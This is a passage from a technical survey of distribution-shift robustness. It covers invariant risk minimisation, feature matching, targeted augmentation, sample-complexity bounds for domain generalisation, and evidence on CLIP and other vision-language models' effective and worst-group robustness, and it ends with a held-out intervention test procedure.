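Kamath and colleagues also ask when invariance across the training environments extends to unseen ones. Suppose a single number θ describes each environment, such as the share of cows on grass. If the data distribution is only assumed to be a continuous function of θ, even infinitely many environments from one part of the range may provide no information about the rest. If the inputs and outcomes take finitely many values and the probabilities are *analytic* functions of θ, invariance across almost any two environments extends to all of them. An analytic function's values on a short interval determine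 it everywhere, so this assumption makes extrapolation possible, as the straight lines and quadratics did earlier.

### ERM catches up

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a test bed that compares methods for unseen environments under equal conditions. Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialised methods, including IRM. The way developers had chosen settings partly explains this. Kamath and colleagues note that in the original experiments with coloured digits, IRM's settings were chosen partly based on accuracy in the test environment. The comparison for risk extrapolation had the same problem.

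The finding has largely held up since. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, cite 2025 work in which well-tuned versions of ERM were still highly competitive on standard benchmarks. But the finding is about average accuracy in a few benchmark environments, so it does not show that ERM has a low worst-case error. It also does not contradict the linear theorem, because these benchmarks probably have too few environments to meet the theorem's condition.

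### More information from each environment

IRM needs so many environments partly because each one gives only one equation for a given p. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) compares whole covariance matrices instead. It assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution, given the label, in every environment. The covariances of the spurious features can be almost anything, as long as they include some random variation that differs between environments.

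Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups. In the first group, it looks for the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances match across environments and discards the rest. It then repeats this on the remaining features with a new group. A combination of spurious features may match by accident in one group but is unlikely to match again in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with how many there are. If each round removes half, 1,000 spurious dimensions take about ten rounds with a few environments each, whereas IRM would need 1,001 environments.

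Chen and colleagues prove that the older methods can fail even with the extra structure. With no more training environments than spurious dimensions, IRM may still use spurious features. Under similar conditions, any linear classifier that reaches a certain accuracy in every training environment is wrong at least half the time once the means of the spurious features flip. The ERM solution plausibly reaches that accuracy.

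The drawback is that the algorithm requires a stronger notion of invariance. If cows are larger in one country than in the other, the distribution of size given "cow" changes, so the algorithm discards size even if larger animals are more likely to be cows in both countries. It also assumes linear mixing, unlimited examples per environment and a known number of invariant dimensions.

Research on *causal representation learning* has the more ambitious goal of recovering the hidden variables behind the inputs, such as the objects and lighting behind a photograph, and their causal relations. Chandler Squires, Anna Seigal and colleagues proved in 2023 that one intervention on each hidden variable is enough if the variables are linearly related, they combine linearly to produce the inputs, and each intervention cuts its variable off from its causes. If even one variable lacks an intervention,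 different causal models can fit all the data. The dose in the drug example also lacked an intervention, although the hospitals could observe it.

Simon Buchholz and colleagues extended the positive result in the same year to nonlinear mixing, with hidden variables that are still linear and Gaussian. The number of interventions needed grows in proportion to the number of variables, so this approach requires no fewer environments than IRM. But it gives the developer a causal model, which can predict the effects of interventions that no training environment contained.

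### Randomising a feature in software

A developer who knows which features are spurious can vary them artificially, without waiting for new environments. For example, cutting a cow out of a pasture photo and pasting it onto a beach intervenes on the background and broadens the training data's coverage.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) studied which features to randomise. Some features that vary between environments are worth keeping. In photographs from wildlife cameras, the number of trees in the background is irrelevant, but the type of habitat helps identify a blurred animal, since wild elephants, for example, do not live in Guatemala. A *targeted augmentation* randomises the irrelevant features and preserves the useful ones.

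Their theory uses a linear regression with unlimited data from D environments, drawn at random from the same distribution as the test environments. Without augmentation, the expected error above the best possible is at least

K (1 − D/p)

where p is the number of environment-dependent dimensions and K is the extra error of a model that ignores all of them. With targeted augmentation, only the useful dimensions count, and the excess error falls roughly as (log D)/D. Take 5 useful and 500 irrelevant dimensions, environments whose means vary ten times as much as the examples within each, and D = 200. The bounds of Gao and colleagues then put the excess error at 60% of K or more without augmentation, and at 6% or less with it. Randomising all environment-dependent features leaves it at K however many environments there are. Ordinary augmentations such as flipping images make no difference when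 data is unlimited.

Experiments on environments held out of training agree with the theory. The scores for animals and birds are averaged over species, and the score for tumours is accuracy.

| Task | Augmentation | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera photographs | Paste the animal onto backgrounds from cameras that also recorded its species | 33.3% | 36.5% |
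| Tumours in tissue slides | Vary the colour of the stain | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Birds in sound recordings | Paste the call into recordings from the same region, vary the gain | 31.8% | 37.8% |

Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any habitat gave 34.7%. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) starts from the same division of features.

These gains are large by the standards of the field, but a bird classifier at 37.8% is still far from reliable. The protection also covers only features that the developer thought of and could change without altering the label. Photo editing, for example, cannot show what a patient's symptoms would have been at a different dose.

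### Rules that use few features

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) derives a guarantee from a single training environment. It considers a network that learned to tell cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel was always red. The training data is also consistent with a rule that swaps the two answers when that pixel is yellow. People find such a rule absurd because it depends on an unnecessary feature.

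To make this precise, suppose that the true rule depends on at most k of n features, and that the learner considers only rules of this kind. After a number of examples of order

(d + k log n)/ε

up to smaller logarithmic factors, every such rule that fits the training data has an error of at most ε with high probability. Here d measures the flexibility of rules on any k features. The search among features is cheap: for k = 3 and a million features, k log n is only about 41. The bound holds for every test distribution in which the features used by the true rule or the learned one have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change arbitrarily, so the two distributions need not overlap at all.

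The condition has to include the features that the learned rule uses. A learner that allows two features may pick "cat or dog, swapped if the pixel is yellow", and the theorem then gives no guarantee for images with a yellow pixel. If k is 1 and "looks like a cat" is one of the given features, the learner cannot pick the swapped rule. Raw pixels don't include such a feature. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the result to rules that depend on a few combinations of the inputs, but a developer still has to justify the assumption that so few matter.

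Sparsity doesn't help with the hospital records that list each dose twice. The rules "use the dose given" and "use the dose prescribed" are equally sparse, and both fit the training data. Once the new hospital changes the doses given, the joint distribution of the two columns differs from the one in training, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### How many environments, and how different

The results so far rest on assumptions about how the features arise. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) assumes only that training and test environments are drawn at random from the same distribution, and that some classifier in a chosen class has an acceptable error in all of them. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across the training environments.

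Pooled ERM can fail here because it minimizes average error, so it selects a classifier with 0% error in half of the environments and 50% in the rest over one with 30% error in all of them.

For a finite list of classifiers, we can calculate how many training environments are enough. A classifier that fails in a share γ of all environments passes in n random ones with probability (1 − γ)ⁿ. With 1,000 classifiers on the list, 194 environments make it 95% certain that no classifier that fails in at least 5% of all environments passes in every training environment. For γ = 0.1%, the number is about 9,900. The number goes to infinity as γ goes to zero, so no finite number of random environments can guarantee that a classifier works in every environment.

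For infinite classes, Dwork, Hu and Shao replace the length of the list with a *domain shattering dimension*, the largest number of environments on which the classifiers can produce every possible pattern of clear passes and fails. The share of new environments in which the chosen classifier fails is at most on the order of this dimension divided by n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general.

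The shattering dimension is small if the environments resemble each other, and it is never much larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of a model class's flexibility. For a large network, that upper bound is far greater than the number of environments anyone could collect, so a useful guarantee needs a separate reason to believe that the shattering dimension is small.

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that larger differences between environments can make up for having few of them, and that this explains why ERM does well on some benchmarks. In their main regression example, a cause and an effect of Y both predict it, as in the three-variable model. The noise in Y has variance 1, and the noise in the effect has variance 1, 2 and 3 in three environments, or 1 to 30 in thirty. Least squares on the pooled data gives the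 cause 67% of its correct weight with three environments and 94% with thirty.

The average across environments explains this better than the differences between them. The weight depends only on the mean noise variance, which rises from 2 to 15.5, and thirty identical environments with a variance of 15.5 would give the same 94%. The average also explains the result on coloured digits. Replacing a training environment where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time with one where it agrees 50% of the time lowers the pooled agreement from 85% to 70%. This is below the 75% for shape, so ERM can lower its error by switching from colour to shape.

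Zheng and Teng also offer a theorem, but it places no condition on how the learner forms its estimate. As stated, it would cover a classifier that always gives the wrong label, so it cannot serve as a guarantee. Differences between training environments do help methods that compare environments, such as anchor regression, when those differences lie in the same directions as later shifts.

### How many examples from each environment

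Most of these theorems assume unlimited data per environment. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes that the number of examples needed from each of E environments is at least

a/E + b

where a and b depend on the target error and the flexibility of the model. With a = 10,000 and b = 200, for instance, 10 environments would need 1,200 examples each and 1,000 environments would need 210. However many environments there are, the number never falls below b.

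The underlying bound doesn't hold in general, because it allows each environment to have its own best classifier. If half the environments have flipped labels, the best classifier for each environment makes no mistakes, but any single classifier used across all of them is wrong half the time on average, no matter how much data there is. The formula is at most a rough guide for cases where one classifier is nearly best in every environment. Zheng's bound on the error in new environments also includes a term for their distance from the training environments, and the paper acknowledges that training data gives no information about this term.

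Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu drop the assumption of random environments and let an adversary choose both the k training environments and the target. Their example is diagnostic tools that large hospitals develop and remote rural clinics then use. No absolute guarantee is possible, because the k hospitals might all be identical and the clinic different. They therefore aim for a relative guarantee, defined using *admissible* classifiers, which have error at most β in every training environment. On any target, the learner's error should be at most slightly above that of the admissible classifier that does worst on that target.

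If some classifier has an error of at most α < β in every training environment, the total number of examples needed in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

β/(β − α)² × k (d + log(1/δ))

where d is the VC dimension and δ the permitted probability of failure. The lower bound comes from a case with one good classifier and k groups of bad ones. Each group exceeds the limit β in only one hospital and looks as good as the good classifier in all the others. At the clinic, the good classifier makes no mistakes and the bad ones are wrong half the time. A learner that collects too little data from one hospital cannot rule out its group and may end up with an error of 50%.

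If admissible classifiers may fail in a small share γ of the training environments, 1/γ replaces the factor k in the formula. With 1,000 hospitals and γ = 1%, the total falls by a factor of ten. The learner can even skip most of the hospitals, so this goal requires no minimum number of examples per environment. However, the relaxed set contains more classifiers, and the worst of them may do worse at the clinic.

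For the hardest classes of classifiers, labelled examples from the clinic reduce the worst-case requirement by at most a constant factor until the clinic has about (d + log(1/δ))/ε² of them, where ε is the permitted excess error. With that many, the clinic could train a classifier without the hospitals. In the linear drug example, however, only one number was missing, and a modest trial at the clinic would have been enough to estimate it.

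The table lists what each assumption buys, and whether a developer could confirm it from the training data.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Can training data confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing, and more environments than environment-dependent dimensions | Exact IRM finds a predictor whose error stays the same however those features shift | No, because the number of such dimensions is usually unknown |
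| Probabilities are analytic functions of an environment parameter, with finitely many inputs and outcomes | Predictors invariant in almost any two environments are invariant in all | No |
| Invariant features have the same distribution given the label, spurious covariances vary randomly, mixing is linear | Feature matching finds the invariant predictor from logarithmically many environments | Partly: a mismatch between training environments would show, a later one would not |
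| Linear causal model and mixing, with an intervention on each hidden variable | The data identifies the causal model | No, the developer has to know how the interventions work |
| Augmentation randomises the spurious features and preserves the rest, and new environments come from the training distribution | In a linear model, the average excess error falls quickly with the number of environments | Partly, by testing on environments left out of training |
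| The true rule uses few features, and the features used by it and by the model keep their joint distribution | Low error, whatever happens to the other features | No, because the features of the true rule are unknown |
| New environments come from the training distribution, and some classifier does well in all | Low error in all but a small share of new environments | Only that some classifier does well in the training environments |
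| Some classifier does well in every training environment | On any target, an error at most slightly above that of the worst admissible classifier | Yes, but not how high that error is |

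## Reading the scores of large pretrained models on shifted test sets

Developers can confirm few of the assumptions behind these guarantees from training data, so they usually support claims of robustness with test scores. They report accuracy on test sets that differ from the standard one, using a large pretrained model, which is trained on broad data before being adapted to a task. Larger and newer models generally score higher on these tests. How much the scores reveal about unseen shifts depends on the kind of shift in the test and on what else could have raised them.

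### Accuracy on the line

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and from test sets that researchers later built to differ from it. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure as closely as possible. ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.

A model can score higher on a shifted test without being more robust, because a model that is better at recognising objects will score higher on both the standard and the shifted test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, while the second has 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate after the shift, but its accuracy drops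 by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

To separate the two effects, they fit a baseline β to ordinary models, which predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. The *effective robustness* of a model is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

The baseline is usually a straight line on a transformed scale. The probit scale, for example, converts an accuracy to the number z that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a shift lowers z by 0.5 for every ordinary model, the two models compare as follows.

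| Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 63.4% | +11.6 points |
| 90% | 76% | 78.3% | −2.3 points |

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to examine how often accuracy on a shifted test set follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the original one. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in shifted accuracy. For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Changing the architecture, the model size, the length of training or the share of available examples used for training (from 1% to 80%) moved models along the line but not off it.

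This is evidence for scale, since anything that raised standard accuracy also raised accuracy after these shifts. But the gap between the two accuracies remained. Taori and colleagues compared 204 models, including 86 with training methods or architectures meant to improve robustness, and most of these methods had no effect on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, which added at most about 2 points of effective robustness in highly accurate models. Even that was unreliable, because one model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line.

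Under some shifts, there is no linear relationship between standard and shifted accuracy. When Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. This is the underspecification described earlier, and it makes standard accuracy useless for choosing between these models.

### CLIP leaves the line

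*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest match. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the model receives no labelled examples of the task.

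CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural distribution shifts by up to 75%. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 points for most ImageNet models. Years of work on training methods had not produced a comparable improvement, so researchers came to think larger gains in robustness were possible.

CLIP lost much of its advantage on shifted test sets when Radford and colleagues adapted it to ImageNet by fitting a linear classifier to its features. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly, with drops of 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 4.7 on a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in other pretrained models. Effective robustness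 rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then faded, in many cases to zero. At the peak, the models correctly classified 10% of the images that every model in the comparison group got wrong. A zero-shot score on a shifted test set is therefore weak evidence of how a fine-tuned version of the same model will score.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, its distribution, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the loss function.

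"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" isolates the effect of text in training by using the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. It compares models trained on the images and captions, as CLIP is, with models trained on the same images and ordinary class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy on shifted test sets, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

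A second experiment removed most of the text from a dataset of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs, on which CLIP-style training did produce robust models. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of them whose captions contained exactly one class name. This network had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness. Different prompts and loss functions also made little difference, and earlier experiments had shown that a larger sample from the same distribution moves a model along the line. That left the more diverse distribution of the training images as the main cause of the robustness.

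The best-known success of large-scale pretraining supports the distinction between more data and more varied data. Scale still mattered indirectly, because captions let developers collect hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them.

### Overlap with the training data

CLIP may be robust because its training data included images similar to the test images. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of images in 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and overlap rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. They could not check how many duplicates their detector had missed among the 400 million training images.

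Training images can also be very similar to test images without being duplicates. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training images are, then trained new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models with the same standard accuracy.

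*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found CLIP considerably less robust than supervised ImageNet models on its own benchmark, especially to synthetic changes and deliberate attacks. It attributes CLIP's robustness to natural shifts at least partly to overlap between the training data and the test sets. The retraining experiment is stronger evidence about the cause, because it changes the training data and measures the result. It rules out close resemblance as the whole explanation. But removing the most similar images may leave others of the same kind, so a model could still have seen many sketches before being tested on sketches.

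CLIP can also do badly when its training data contains almost nothing similar to the test images. It read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier working on raw pixels, and Radford and colleagues found almost no images like these in the training data. They describe CLIP as an attempt to avoid brittle generalisation by making all data familiar, and call this "a naive assumption that, as MNIST demonstrates, is easy to violate".

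Anyone judging a score should ask for an analysis of the overlap between the test and training data. Test images created after the training data, as ObjectNet's were for CLIP, can't have been copied into it, but they may still closely resemble training images. Test data can also influence a model indirectly, through its developers' choices. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP's scores on full validation sets while developing it, so their choices may have favoured those datasets.

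### When the inputs leave something out

In most image benchmarks, people label each image by looking at it, so the input contains nearly everything that determines the label. The shift is then mostly covariate shift. Records about people, however, usually omit some causes of the outcome, as the hospital records omitted severity.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 22 algorithms and more than 86,000 model configurations on such data. They split each loss of accuracy into one part due to covariate shift and another due to concept shift. Concept shift was the main cause in at least 80% of the 169 pairs of training and test populations with a large loss. The table gives five of their cases, with R², the share of variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line explains.

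| Prediction task and shift | Share of the loss due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Income, from mostly young to mostly older Californians | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health coverage, from 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Traffic accidents, from California to Oregon | 60% | 0.04 |
| Income, from California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, from New York to Bogotá | 100% | 0.51 |

The linear relationship between standard and shifted scores is much weaker in the three cases dominated by concept shift, although the fit does not worsen steadily as the share of concept shift grows. The ranking of the algorithms also changed from one shift to another. A high standard score is therefore poor evidence that a credit-scoring model will work in a new country, even if such scores have been reliable evidence for photographs.

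A strong linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets does not mean that the drop in accuracy is small. In the first case, where the shift was entirely in the inputs, accuracy fell by 11.2 points. Liu and colleagues' method for identifying which kind of shift is responsible requires labelled data from the new population, so it cannot be applied to a shift that nobody has seen.

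### What pretraining can and cannot correct

Covariate shift can cause errors because the new inputs lie outside the support of the fine-tuning data, or because they lie inside it but break a spurious correlation that the model learned there. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps with the first problem but not the second.

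They prove this for logistic regression, a linear classifier, when the fine-tuning inputs vary in only some directions. Gradient descent from initial weights w₀ then ends at

final weights = w* + the part of w₀ perpendicular to all fine-tuning inputs

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. In directions in which the inputs vary, the data determines the weights and overwrites whatever pretraining put there. In all other directions, the pretrained weights survive.

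The same holds for least squares, so we can try it on the drug example. In one version, the records list every dose twice, as given and as prescribed, and the two columns never differ. Gradient descent starting from zero gives each column a weight of 0.4, and the error is 17 when the new hospital changes only the doses given, by 10. If pretraining has instead set a weight of 1 on the dose given and 0 on the dose prescribed, fine-tuning changes these to 0.9 and −0.1, and the error under the same change is only 2.

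Pretraining doesn't help in the original version, where the severity of the illness is hidden. Even a model that starts with the drug's true effect, −2, ends up with a coefficient of 0.8. Because doses vary in the hospital records, training on them replaces the correct initial weight with one that fits the confounded relation between dose and symptoms.

Experiments with deep networks mostly follow this pattern. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet images in two ways. In the first, the tint was related to the class during fine-tuning but not in the test. In the second, tints appeared only in the test. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to the first shift but substantial effective robustness to the second. The same study compared 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models with a baseline from 78 models trained from scratch. Some pretrained models did much better than the baseline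 on sketches. On ImageNetV2, which looks very much like ImageNet, the best pretrained model beat the baseline by only 1.80 points, even though the largest had a billion parameters and learned from two billion image-text pairs. The gain may be small because ImageNetV2 has harder images, rather than because ImageNet is biased.

They present the distinction as a rule of thumb. In one apparent exception from language processing, pretrained models sometimes cope better with a spurious correlation because they learn more from the few training examples that contradict it.

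Fine-tuning on a small, well-chosen dataset can correct biases that pretraining does not. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier of hair colour can use gender as a shortcut. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the whole collection gave little effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then took photographs of women and made a copy of each with only the hair colour changed. Fine-tuning on just 64 of these original and edited images produced a model that was both accurate and robust, and it generalised to men. Editing only the hair colour broke its link to other features, and pretraining made up for the lack of variety in 64 images of women.

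### Splitting the test set

Even when accuracy on a shifted test set has a strong linear correlation with standard accuracy, better models can do worse on some group of inputs. Suppose one model scores 60% on every part of a shifted test set. A second, with higher standard accuracy, scores 80% on 70% of the images and 40% on the rest. The second model averages 68%, so it looks more robust, although it does worse on 30% of the images.

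Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in widely used benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimisation method to search the shifted test data for a subset of a chosen size on which models with higher accuracy on the standard test data had lower accuracy. The table lists the largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation between the two accuracies.

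| Test set | Share of examples in the subset |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | about 77% |
| Toxic online comments, by demographic group | about 50% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, two new hospitals | 25% and 40% |
| Objects in photographs from another collection | 30% |
| Animals at a new camera location | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation between standard and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on the subset, which held three quarters of the images. Shifted accuracy on the other quarter rose enough with standard accuracy to hide the decline on the subset. The patients for whom models with higher standard accuracy did worse included those with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

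Several checks suggest that the method isn't just finding negative correlations in noise, even though it searches for them. Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlations on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the subsets it found are not just collections of hard images. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the search and the final measurement used different families of architectures. But the final measurement used the same examples as the search, so it doesn't show how often a deployed model would meet such cases. A negative correlation also doesn't necessarily mean a high error, and every model still did better than chance on the tissue slides.

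Zero-shot vision-language models were an exception. On the same subsets, their standard and shifted accuracies were positively correlated, with coefficients of 0.62 or more. This could mean they avoid the shortcuts the other models learned from each dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating these correlations as proof of robustness, because the models were never trained specifically on the "standard" data, and their web training data may include both the standard and the shifted images.

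### What predicted robustness in 194 models

Vision-language models can still pick up spurious correlations from the web. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) compares 194 public models, all tested zero-shot. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, come from 16 families and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples each.

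Besides ImageNet, the comparison used two tasks with known spurious features. One is classifying hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature. The other is classifying cars in UrbanCars as urban or country types. Each UrbanCars image combines a car, a background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The background and the object can each match the car type or conflict with it, which gives eight groups of images. The score is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

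This is a much better measure here than an average. Apart from sampling error, it gives the exact worst case over all mixtures of the eight groups, but it doesn't cover backgrounds or objects outside them.

The next table shows rank correlations across the models, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, hair colour | Worst group, cars |
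|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Model size predicted ordinary accuracy well but did not predict robustness to two spurious features at once. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on the worst group of cars.

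Larger models are often trained on more or better data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On the worst group of cars, it was more accurate in 12 comparisons and less accurate in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. This nearly even split suggests that the effect of size is unpredictable more than harmful. In one series of four models, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest; in another series of three, it was 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%.

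The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 in the group where background and object both agreed with the type of car, but 0.16 in the group where both conflicted with it. Larger models may therefore be more accurate partly because they use context better, which helps only when the context is reliable. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was at least 0.50 in every group.

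However, more data helped only up to a point. On the worst group of cars, models trained on unfiltered web data averaged 21% with 13 million examples, 41% with 128 million, 62% with 1 billion and 61% with 12.8 billion. Sarridis and colleagues also stress data quality. Models trained on one curated dataset of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered one of similar size, and they attribute the difference to curation alone. That goes too far, because the curated dataset comes from the same project as the MobileCLIP2 models, which had the highest average of any family on this task. Those models' architecture and training method may have contributed. At 1 billion examples, filtered and unfiltered data both averaged 62.0%. Their comparisons of otherwise matched models do support a general benefit from larger and curated datasets.

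The best model overall reached 86.4% accuracy on the worst group of cars and 89.2% on the worst group for hair colour. So large pretrained models can resist these particular shortcuts rather well, and developers can identify those that do through testing. The results cover two tasks and models that are fairly small by current standards. The correlations also depend on prompt wording. With different prompts, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on cars was 0.19 instead of 0.05, still far below the 0.49 for data size.

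### Changes that break some answers and repair others

Average accuracy can stay almost constant after a shift while many individual answers change. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models multiple-choice questions about images, then repeated the questions after shifting, cropping, scaling or rotating each image, or adding text to it.

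In a test of a 2-billion-parameter model on 27,944 shifted versions of images, 694 answers changed from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by less than 0.3 percentage points, although these changes affected 4.7% of the answers. Across all types of shift, 37.6% of the images had at least one version that changed the model's answer.

Both kinds of transition generally became more common as models grew. The table compares smaller and larger models from three families.

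| Model | Accuracy on original images | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 53.0% | 67.1% |

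Wani and colleagues conclude that robustness does not improve with scale. Their results support this for these model families, although the rate of changed answers does not rise steadily with size, as the 8-billion-parameter model shows. A low rate doesn't by itself show robustness, because a model that ignored the image would never change its answer. Their 32-billion-parameter model had the most changed answers in its family, but they don't rely on this result because the model's accuracy on the original images was unusually low with their scoring method.

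The most disruptive change was adding text such as "Answer is X", where X was never the model's own answer. It altered 19.2% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers, compared with 6.4% for random text and 4.3% for an empty box. Such text is closer to a misleading instruction than to an ordinary change of scene, so developers should report it separately from rotations and crops.

### From an average to a worst case

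A model can have a low average error on a fixed test set and still have a very high error in a rare setting, as with the cow detector that failed on beaches. The average does not limit the error on images that differ from all those in the test set without a further assumption.

Harder test sets don't solve the problem of measuring worst-case error. Researchers built one ImageNet variant, ImageNet-A, using only photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among models better than ResNet-50. ImageNet-A is close to a worst case for ResNet-50, but a newer model may be weak on different images.

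Miller and colleagues' simple theory of the line also shows why good scores on many shifts can coexist with a very bad worst case. In their model, the inputs of two classes form Gaussian clouds in a high-dimensional space, and a shift moves their centres in a random direction. One example is a linear classifier with 97.7% accuracy in 100,000 dimensions, under a shift that moves each centre by three standard deviations of the noise, in opposite directions for the two classes. Accuracy changes by less than 0.15 points with at least 95% probability, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. If a shift of the same size points directly against the classifier, accuracy falls to 15.9%.

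Such a shift can arise without an adversary. If many models have learned to rely on the same spurious feature, any change that reverses the feature's relation to the label works against all of them. A developer could test a model on a thousand random shifts of this size without trying one that resembles this reversal.

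## Testing a model on interventions withheld from training

Random shifts can easily miss the one that matters, so a more direct test is for the developer to choose an intervention deliberately. The developer leaves it out of the training data, trains a model on the rest and measures the error on the cases left out. Because the developer knows exactly what the training data lacks, they can vary the amount of data, the model size and the diversity of the training conditions separately to see which reduces that error.

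In the drug example, suppose one hospital has raised every dose by one unit for reasons unrelated to severity. The developer withholds this hospital's data and fits the regression to data from the others. If the drug's true effect is t = −2, the error is about 1 for new patients at the ordinary hospitals and 8.84 at the withheld one. Training on more patients from the ordinary hospitals or using a larger model would not change this.

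The full test has five steps:

1. Choose a factor that someone can set, such as the dose or the background of a photograph, and list its possible values.
2. Before training, put some values or combinations aside for the final test, and a separate group aside for choosing settings.
3. Train several models, changing only one thing at a time: the number of examples, the number of parameters, or the number of different values in the training data. Repeat each run with several random seeds.
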